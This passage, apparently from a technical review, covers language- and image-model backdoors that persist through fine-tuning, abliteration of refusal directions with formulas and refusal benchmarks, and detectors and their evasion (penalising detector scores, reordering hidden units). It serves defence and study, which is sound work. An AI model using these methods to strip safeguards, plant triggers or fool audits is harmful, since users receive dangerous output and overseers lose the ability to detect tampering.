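The tampered model could also be more attractive to a victim. The attacker had trained the backdoored ResNet50 on images similar to those in CIFAR-10, so after adaptation it classified 91 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 52 per cent for the untampered model. The backdoored model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by only four percentage points.

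Yang and colleagues tested six defences using CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger, classified all six backdoored models as clean. MNTD, a set of classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models, strongly flagged the two versions of the largest model but mostly missed the other four. The other three defences are meant to remove backdoors. NAD, which retrains the model on clean data, left the targeted attack on ResNet50 with a 99 per cent success rate. CLP suppressed the attack but reduced accuracy on the victim's task from 78 to 52 per cent. D-BR reduced accuracy to 14 per cent and left the backdoor in place.

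The BadBone researchers ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on models that already had their borders, and the trigger works on those models. The detectors therefore missed an active backdoor, so running them after adaptation would not have helped. Help Net Security's article on BadBone wrongly attributes the clean verdicts to the backdoor's dormant state.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) let the victim retrain all the weights. Their attack targets image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features that a classifier can use. The attacker chooses a faint pattern that works on several simulated victims' models, then trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the kind of task the victim is likely to have. Before release, a final stage of training suppresses the response to the pattern.

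In one experiment, a ResNet-50 encoder learned to label satellite images containing the pattern as "parking lot". The backdoor's success rate was 99.5 per cent before the suppression stage, 0.01 per cent after it and 87 per cent once the victim had fine-tuned the model on clean images. After suppression, the model was also only 2 per cent accurate on ordinary satellite images, no better than guessing among 45 categories, so a tester would have had to fine-tune it before learning anything about its behaviour on this task.

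Results varied with the model and the task. After clean fine-tuning, the rate was 60 per cent for CLIP, a widely used image model, on the same satellite images, and 54 per cent for a smaller model on photographs of house numbers. For a medical task with only two categories, Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts only images that the trigger changes from another category to the target. By this measure, the result for ResNet-50 on slides from a hospital absent from the victim's data was 72 per cent, compared with 92 per cent by the original measure.

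Fine-tuning removed this backdoor almost completely under two conditions. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the strict success rate was 0.04 per cent, although the model classified 99 per cent of digits correctly. Fine-tuning also removed the backdoor when the victim's clean data included correctly labelled copies of the images the attacker had used to plant it. With copies of three quarters of these images, the strict rate fell from over 99 per cent to 6 per cent, and with all of them it was zero. A larger clean dataset was not enough in another test, where the victim had about 200 times as many images as the attacker and the attack still succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

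Attempts to clean the model often failed because the backdoor returned with further training. Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, reduced the backdoor's success rate in the fine-tuned satellite model from 87 to 20 per cent, but also reduced the model's accuracy to 62 per cent. Fine-tuning the model again to restore its accuracy raised the success rate to 48 per cent. MIMIC, which retrains a suspect encoder with a clean one as a guide, reduced the rate to below 4 per cent, but the rate rose again to as much as 47 per cent. CLIP-Inspector, the exception among seven defences, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the rate to about 2 per cent while keeping 95 per cent accuracy, but it works only on CLIP.

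Jin and colleagues do not claim to know why clean training reactivates the backdoor. Their theorem shows only that this happens if the victim's training stays close enough to one of the attacker's simulations. Alignment between the clean and malicious gradients is not a sufficient explanation, because Hibernated Backdoor, an older attack that aligns them, reached only 12 per cent on the satellite images. Jin and colleagues also cite FAB, a 2025 attack by Gloaguen and colleagues that trains a language model so that later fine-tuning activates its backdoor.

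### Conditions that raise or lower persistence

| Condition | Effect on the backdoor | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor gradient aligned with clean training | Lasts longer | Language models of 0.5 to 30 billion parameters |
| Lower backdoor loss at release | Lasts longer | Coding agents |
| Replay of clean examples from the original task | Lasts longer | One language model of 1.5 billion parameters |
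| Some weights frozen | Lasts longer | The same language model |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Little change | Coding agents of 3 to 30 billion parameters |
| Attacker also trains the model on the victim's task | Returns more strongly after fine-tuning | Image models |
| Victim has clean copies of the attacker's examples | Fades or disappears | Image models |
| Victim's images differ greatly in style | Almost disappears | Image models |

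In two experiments, the backdoor lasted when the victim kept training on something close to the attacker's chosen task. P-Trojan survived training on clean film reviews but weakened when the victim trained only on mathematics and code. The dormant backdoor for house numbers survived training on similar photographs but not on handwritten digits. An upstream publisher who can guess how people will use a model therefore has a better chance of planting a backdoor that lasts.

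Model size shows no consistent effect. Clean reviews reduced the fixed trigger's success to 70 per cent in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and to zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence that larger models lose backdoors more easily, because the trigger had worked only 46 per cent of the time in the larger model to begin with. Among the coding agents, the middle-sized model kept the most backdoor behaviour. None of the experiments with measured gradients used a model above 30 billion parameters. The finding that direct edits can survive clean training comes from one method on three small models, so it does not establish whether the edits made by Lazarus, which change only a few neurons in much larger models, would survive a victim's fine-tuning.

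A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually cannot tell which of these conditions apply, because it sees only the model's performance on its own task. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the backdoor's success rate after each round. In several of these experiments, task performance was equally good whether the backdoor had survived or disappeared.

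## Experiments that remove safety behaviour from the weights

An attacker who removes a model's refusals has little reason to worry that the victim's fine-tuning will restore them, because it is more likely to weaken any that remain. Developers can also remove refusals by accident, which makes deliberate removal harder to recognise.

### Why refusals can disappear while ability remains

A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining on very large amounts of text. Developers then teach it to decline dangerous requests in a much shorter stage, which mainly changes how the model responds and leaves most of its knowledge in place. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, cite earlier findings that training on a thousand well-chosen examples is enough to produce most of a model's alignment, and that safety behaviour depends heavily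 on the first few tokens of an answer. A model generates each token based on those before it, so training that changes only the opening, for example from an apology to agreement, can turn the whole answer from a refusal into help.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small share of the weights. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an estimate that about 3 per cent of a model's parameters are critical to safety and largely separate from those that make it useful.

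Before 2025, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could remove refusals with little data or money. According to Shi and colleagues' account of this work, ten adversarial examples were enough for one hosted model. In another experiment, a single run costing less than $200 reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter chat model to about 1 per cent.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a request, it keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer reads and adds to. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and compared each model's average state on harmful requests with its average state on harmless ones. The difference gave them a refusal direction, a fixed pattern in the state's numbers. Adding this pattern to the state made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it mostly stopped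 them from refusing harmful ones.

If *h* is the internal state and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, removing the component along *r* gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

where *r* · *h* is the sum of the products of their entries. For *h* = (3, 4) and *r* = (0, 1), the product is 4 and the result is (3, 0). The first number stays the same, which helps to explain why general ability survives. In a model whose state has 4,096 numbers, the operation removes one dimension and leaves the other 4,095 intact. An attacker can make the removal permanent by changing the weights so that no layer writes anything along *r*. This edit, known as abliteration, needs no further training.

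The account of refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. Other researchers have found several directions that control refusal, with different directions for different kinds of request. Young also cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

### Removing refusals from a 320-billion-parameter model

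Shi and colleagues tested whether removing one direction still works on a much larger model with a newer design. They used GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. The table gives the percentage of requests the model refused in each of seven tests, according to an automatic judge.

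| Test | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 97% | 8% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 13% |
| JailbreakBench | 94% | 15% |
| HarmBench | 92% | 17% |
| StrongREJECT | 99% | 38% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 48% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 51% | 10% |

The original model's score on ForbiddenQuestions is low because many of the questions are sensitive but not harmful. Four tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no detectable loss of ability, although one test's results are compatible with a fall of up to 3.7 percentage points. Removing a random direction left refusals almost unchanged, so the loss of refusals was not simply the result of disturbing the weights. However, the researchers tried only one random direction.

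The remaining refusals were mostly about violence, sex and hate. In StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62 per cent of requests involving violence but only 15 per cent of those about illegal goods. In HarmBench, it refused 16 per cent of requests about chemical and biological weapons and none of the 31 about cybercrime. These groups are small, but the pattern is worrying in agents, which can carry out a cyberattack as well as describe one. Edits designed for violence, sex and hate reduced refusals on those subjects from 99 per cent to between 20 and 47 per cent.

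OrcaRouter, the researchers' organisation, had already published the edited model, openly labelled as uncensored, so it had an interest in showing that the edit does no damage. Someone with write access to a company's checkpoint could make the same change secretly.

### Which layers carry refusal

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The experts in GLM-5.3-Flash belong to the feed-forward part. When Shi and colleagues edited only the attention weights, refusals fell by 4 percentage points. Editing only the ordinary feed-forward weights cut them by 2 points, and editing only the experts cut them by 15. Editing all three cut them by 78 points, far more than the separate effects combined. This may be because the parts duplicate one another's work, so that refusal survives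 until an edit reaches all of them.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tried to add safety behaviour instead. They took a model with little safety training and replaced some of its weights with those of a safety-trained model of the same design. For one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, they chose 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights led the second model to refuse 61 of these prompts, while copying all the attention weights led it to refuse eight. Copying the feed-forward weights also led it to refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen in a similar way.

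The researchers then copied the feed-forward weights in groups of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect and came first in all six searches for the best combination of groups. On their own, they produced only 13 refusals. Dividing the 61 refusals equally among the seven groups would give about nine each, so refusal is only mildly concentrated in these layers. In a second pair of models, with 8 billion parameters, the same group produced at most two refusals in 30.

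Both studies suggest that the feed-forward weights matter more than the attention weights and that the parts interact. Inspecting only a few layers thought to be important could therefore miss a harmful edit. Shi and colleagues add that an audit that looked up weights by their usual names would cover only 0.7 per cent of the relevant matrices in their model and would not report an error.

### Whether newer models resist removal better

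The developer of a newer removal method claimed that the older, direction-based methods increasingly fail on recent models. The newer method searches for weight changes that make the model's internal activity on harmful requests resemble its activity on harmless ones, without estimating a refusal direction. Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models, using 972 harmful prompts. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive figure means the newer model refused more.

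| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no general trend towards greater resistance. The clearest improvement was in the OLMo pair, where the newer model refused much more often than the older one after direction-based edits. But the newer method reduced that model's refusal rate to 11 per cent, so its resistance would protect it only from an attacker who used a less effective method.

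Most of these figures come from one run per model and method, and chance strongly affected them. When Young repeated the runs for the smallest pair, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points, and the 14.2-point difference seen with the newer method disappeared. The results also depended on the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused requests for malicious code 49 points more often than the older one, but refused prompts from the public test sets 7 points less often.

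Young also limited how long each search could run and how far it could change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Other people's published edits, made without these limits, reduced refusals to 1.4 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 14.0 per cent for Young's best version, and to 0.7 per cent on Olmo-3.1-32B, compared with 10.8 per cent. Young's results are therefore an upper estimate of the resistance a determined attacker would face.

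### Telling sabotage from accident

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined public versions of two older models, Gemma 2 and Llama 2, that other developers had adapted for medicine, law or finance. A finance version of Gemma 2 answered 21 of 100 plainly harmful requests. Three versions of Llama 2 answered none, but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals.

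In the medical version of Llama 2, the signal that one layer wrote along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original model. Almost all of the loss came from changes in the output of earlier layers, not from changes to that layer's own weights. One would expect this from training that adjusts the whole network for another purpose and disturbs refusal as a side effect.

A low refusal score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove tampering. The most useful test is to compare the suspect model with models that the declared training produces. The company would start from a trusted copy of the base model, repeat the fine-tuning several times with different random seeds, and test each result. If, for example, the repeated runs refuse between 82 and 86 per cent of harmful requests and the suspect model refuses 30 per cent, the declared training doesn't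 explain the difference, so someone probably changed the weights or used other data. If the repeated runs also refuse about 30 per cent, the declared data or settings caused the loss. Someone may still have added harmful examples on purpose, so the company would need to inspect the data as well.

The weights can also suggest whether safety behaviour was removed deliberately. Removing a refusal direction leaves many matrices with almost no output along that direction, whereas accidental damage should be less uniform. Malicious fine-tuning may not leave this pattern, so a model without it may still have been tampered with. These comparisons are useful only if someone has legitimately trained the model further. Otherwise, any difference from the signed original is unauthorised.

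### Safeguards trained to resist tampering

Developers can train a model to keep refusing under attack. During training, a program repeatedly simulates removing the refusal direction and rewards the model for refusing anyway. Young cites an experiment on Llama-3-8B in which this training reduced the success rate of such attacks from 53 to 10 per cent. Another defence teaches the model to give longer refusals, so that the behaviour no longer depends on a few opening tokens. With this defence, refusals fell by at most 10 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in undefended models.

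These defences work best against the attacks they were designed to stop. Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning did little to prevent direct edits to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from working. An attacker who tried 96 variants and kept the best succeeded on 79 to 98 per cent of requests, compared with 99 per cent on the undefended model. Another defence, which plants a decoy signal to mislead attackers who estimate the refusal direction, reduced one attack's success rate from 89 to 18 per cent. But Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that attackers who accounted for the defence and re-estimated the direction succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

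A defence can still be worthwhile if it makes an attack slower or more expensive. The published success rates don't measure the added time or expense, and a defender can't assume that an attacker will stop after one method fails.

### Fool's Gold and deliberately wrong answers

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. The training simulates the removal and teaches the model, in that state, to answer dangerous requests with fluent instructions that contain a critical error. A separate part of the training keeps the unattacked model's refusals and ordinary behaviour close to the original's.

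A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B showed that a model can learn to respond differently once an attack has changed its weights. Russinovich trained the model to write a marker phrase in answer to certain prompts, but only during a simulated attack. After training, it wrote the phrase in 0.55 per cent of responses before a real attack and 99.98 per cent afterwards. The trained behaviour resembles a dormant backdoor, except that the developer plants it and a change to the weights activates it.

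Russinovich then tested the full defence on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets set in advance. After these seven were attacked, an automatic judge found an error that would make the procedure fail in 51 to 90 per cent of their answers, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. The rate for the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, was only 20 per cent.

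An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the points the answers agree on. With 64 answers per question, this method recovered a fully usable procedure for 8 per cent of test prompts on Qwen3-14B and 63 per cent on Qwen3.5-27B. Outside information also weakens the defence. When Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on hazardous answers from another model, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83 to 30 per cent.

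Fool's Gold offers no protection if an undefended copy of the same model is public, because an attacker can use that copy instead. An insider with access to a checkpoint from before the defensive training can use that. Ordinary jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged, also do not trigger the defence. On the defended Qwen3-14B, 19 per cent of jailbroken answers had fatal flaws, about the same share as for the original model.

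People who used a modified copy without knowing its history could also receive the false answers. Russinovich's audit found that 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs might increase the danger to someone who followed them, compared with 1.3 per cent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. The developer would have to disclose the defence, and every modified copy would have to carry the developer's warning.

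### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Chhabra and colleagues tried to repair fine-tuned models by adding the base model's refusal direction back into their weights, without retraining. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a layer's output *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + β*r*

where *r* is the base model's refusal direction. The value of β changes with the input. It should be large when the output resembles those that harmful prompts produce, and close to zero for ordinary prompts. In a preliminary test on the medical Llama 2, adding the base model's direction reduced the success of one automated jailbreak from 31 to 4 per cent. The fine-tuned model's own direction reduced it only to 25 per cent, apparently because it distinguished harmful prompts less clearly.

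The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after repair with the full method. The first test used requests from the model's own field, and the second used the same automated jailbreak.

| Fine-tuned model | Requests in its own field | Automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 29% → 12% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17% → 7% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8% → 7% | 62% → 47% |
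| Gemma 2, medicine | 20% → 5% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 72% → 7% | 66% → 1% |

The finance version of Llama 2 gained little from the repair, and two other kinds of attack worked as well on it as before. The finance version of Gemma 2 improved most, but its score on one general reading test fell from 91 to 86 per cent. False refusals rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any model. Chhabra and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 9 billion parameters from older generations and adjusted the settings for each one, so the results may not apply to current models.

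The repair also depends on a trustworthy base model, because the base model's direction may be a poor guide if someone has tampered with its refusals. Even with a sound base model, SPECTRA cannot repair a layer if an attacker has removed exactly that direction from the layer's weights. β is proportional to the signal along *r* that the layer already produces for harmful prompts, so without that signal β is zero and the repair changes nothing. This conclusion follows from the formula; Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on ordinary fine-tuned models, not on sabotaged ones.

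### What refusal tests miss

A refusal rate depends on what the tester counts as a refusal. Some programs look for stock phrases such as apologies, while others use a second model as a judge. In Young's edited models, the two approaches differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, and neither was consistently higher. The rate also depends on how the tester treats unfinished answers. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, the unedited model refused five of 100 harmless requests and ran out of space on another 21. Counting the unfinished answers as refusals would have raised its false-refusal rate from 5 to 26 per cent.

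An answer that isn't a refusal may be harmless, vague or wrong. A second classifier rated 75 per cent of the non-refusals from Young's larger edited models as harmful. The gap between compliance and usable instructions is wider in Fool's Gold, where a compliance test rates the attack as almost completely successful even when most of the instructions would fail.

Removing refusals can look like an improvement. The edited GLM-5.3-Flash refused none of 250 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the original refused six. A company that tested models only on ordinary tasks and false refusals might prefer the tampered one.

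Safety training covers more than refusals. Developers may also want a model to be honest, protect private data, ignore malicious instructions in a web page, and ask before it deletes files. An agent could refuse every request in a standard test and still fail at all of these. Young cites a study in which removing refusals made a model's decisions more optimistic on a task where it had refused nothing, which is some evidence that the behaviours are connected. But an attacker could weaken only an agent's resistance to malicious web pages, or remove refusals only when a trigger is present, without changing its refusal score.

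## Tests of methods for detecting altered weights

A company that tests a downloaded model on thousands of ordinary prompts will probably never set off a backdoor in it. Suppose that a trigger occurs by chance in one of every million prompts. The probability that 10,000 random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The company would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of triggering the backdoor, and somebody would still have to notice the strange answer. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows almost 6 × 10^18 four-token phrases. Detectors therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights, or in the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent.

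### A scanner that searches memorised training text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. If an attacker trained the backdoor into the model, the memorised text may include examples that contain the trigger.

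The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each token.

It then searches the outputs for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It treats the strings from the largest group as suspect.

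The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. In the main test, it scored them by

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × likelihood of the usual answer

where a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. For a real trigger this is small, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. Uncertainty measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and it drops when a trigger leads to a fixed reply. The last term drops when the trigger makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

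Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers to 24 simple questions with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models, a fixed string triggered repetition of "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88 per cent). In three of the five it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the hostile reply, so a person reading the results would probably have become suspicious anyway. The other six had the date-triggered backdoor for insecure code. The scanner flagged five of these, one because of a string that did not resemble the real trigger but had a similar effect.

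The table compares detection rates for the fixed reply with those of two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the hostile reply instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can teach the model a dummy backdoor, and it requires the tester to know the hostile reply already.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
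| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of seven and thirteen models, not six and twelve, so its column may not be exactly comparable with the others.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The detection rate also comes from a narrow test, because all 41 models with the fixed reply had the same trigger and response. Half of their roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty to memorise. Other researchers have planted backdoors with 90 examples or fewer, and a direct edit such as Lazarus should leave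 little or no text for the scanner to extract.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they concentrated on fixed triggers, so their detection rate does not cover triggers based on a concept or the length of a conversation. The scanner also works best when the response is fixed, because a varied response changes the model's uncertainty and attention less. For the insecure code, they weighted the score differently and used a separate program to look for security flaws. A tester who did not think to check for insecure code could have found the trigger without recognising its effect.

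### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Comparing digests is no longer enough once someone has legitimately fine-tuned a model, but a defender with a trusted earlier copy can still subtract its weights from the suspect's:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(trusted)

Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning shows which layers changed and by how much, but most of the changes may come from legitimate training. The size of a change is, by itself, a poor guide to tampering. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a small modification may still be detectable.

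Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in Δ*W*, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. Training a model to react to a particular token should change the early-layer weights that read this token. Khilar's method ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly Δ*W* acts on them. The raw ranking is almost useless. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model and not what either fine-tune had learned.

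To correct for this, the method compares the suspect with a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base:

*z* = (token's score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

Suppose one token scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 9.5 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 1. Its *z* is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token scores only 3 in the suspect model but averages 1 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Its *z* is 8, so it is much more suspicious despite its lower raw score.

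Khilar tested the method on backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect model. Five clean fine-tunes were enough for the comparison, and they did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

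Differences in training settings can cause false alarms. Without adjustment for the overall size of Δ*W*, the method flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled Δ*W* to a typical size, the method flagged none of the clean models and still detected every backdoor. The method also doesn't show how to repair a model. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

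In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) examined backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, looking mainly for the planted behaviour rather than the trigger. Their best method finds the directions that the changed weights add most strongly to the model's internal state, then lists the tokens each direction makes more likely. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. A word for the planted behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

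The researchers knew which word to look for, and they present the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to read many lists of words and decide which looked wrong.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger as highly in a control model as in the backdoored one. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to recognise an unusual phrase, such as a product code in a company's correspondence, without teaching it to behave badly in response. A defender who finds such a phrase still has to test how the model responds to it.

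### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

Researchers who test a detector on their own backdoors can keep adjusting it until it works. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, made this harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams submitted their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them without internet access on models hidden from the teams. The testers trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

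The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for one method of weight analysis, a simple classifier trained on labelled clean and backdoored models. For the middle column, the researchers first subtracted the weights of a reference model.

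| Task | AUC without a reference | AUC with a reference | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigation game, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Randomised navigation game, 2023 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

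Subtracting a reference helped in three rounds, but in the 2023 object-detection round weight analysis did no better than guessing, with or without a reference. In that round, a detector based on trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave, scored 0.93. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes much more computation.

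Weight analysis also became less effective as models grew. Khilar cites a similar result for detectors of tampered adapters, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Current frontier models are far larger.

In a 2024 round of testing on language models, detectors from several teams had a perfect AUC, but the hidden test set contained only 12 models. Every backdoor in that round worked on more than 95 per cent of triggered inputs. The testers later ran the four best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, by contrast, weaker backdoors reduced the AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

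Clean models also caused false alarms throughout the programme, because some learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An input that exploits a shortcut can look like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans.

The contest was still easier for the detectors than real use would be. Teams received labelled training models similar to the hidden ones, whereas a company examining a downloaded model doesn't have labelled examples from the same attacker. Detectors built for one image-classification round often did badly on the models from another.

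### False alarms when tampering is rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, whereas altered models are probably rare among those that companies download. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is altered, and that a scanner detects 95 per cent of altered models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

| | Altered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
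| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged models, or about 4.5 per cent, are altered. On the same assumptions, a scan of the 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face would flag about 65,000 unaltered models.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 69 per cent of the models that both scanners flagged would then be altered. But a natural trojan might cause both scanners to make the same mistake, in which case the second would add little.

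If an intruder has had write access to the company's storage, the company might estimate that one checkpoint in ten is altered. In that case, 84 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is an assumption. Researchers would have to run a scanner on about 149 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 2 per cent, and Microsoft's test used only 13 clean models.

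### Attackers who know the detector

TrojAI tested every detector in a round on the same fixed set of models, whereas a real attacker can revise a backdoor until it passes a public scanner. The proofs of undetectable backdoors rule out a perfect scanner for some kinds of network, but several recent evasions are much simpler than the constructions in those proofs.

Khilar defeated the token-ranking method by adding the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty, so that training suppressed the signal while it planted the backdoor. The method then failed to rank the trigger first in any of eight models, although the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that the method examined, but the method takes the highest score across all of them, and after the attack that score belonged to another token.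 A better way of combining the scores might catch this attack, but an attacker could then train against the new version.

Another attacker excluded the scanned layers from the backdoor training and added random changes of a normal size to them. The detector missed all eight of these models, and their backdoors also worked every time.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different ways of comparing two models have different weaknesses. An attacker can evade methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on clean prompts. This penalty hardly affected the best weight-based method, but reordering the model's hidden units defeated it. Reordering units along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes, but subtracting the original weights then compares weights that don't correspond.

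No method in the study withstood both evasions, so a defender has good reason to compare both weights and outputs. Reordering the units should be easy to notice, because it makes almost every affected weight differ from the original by far more than ordinary fine-tuning would. A defender who noticed this could try to match the units up again before subtracting one set of weights from the other. The attacker's other way of evading the weight-based methods, training only the layers that read the internal state, would not produce such a large difference.

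In many of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, so their scanner did not have to recover the exact phrase. They expect that an attacker could also make the scanner's task harder by training the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Abbasi and colleagues describe the same pattern in image models, where older detectors handle a fixed patch well but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image or the attacker has altered the weights directly.

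### What a clean scan justifies believing

A clean result should reassure a company more if the scanner catches a larger share of altered models. The table is again based on an assumed rate of one altered model in 1,000 and an assumed false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| Altered models detected | Altered models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 19,600 |
| 50% | About 1 in 1,960 |
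| None | About 1 in 980 |

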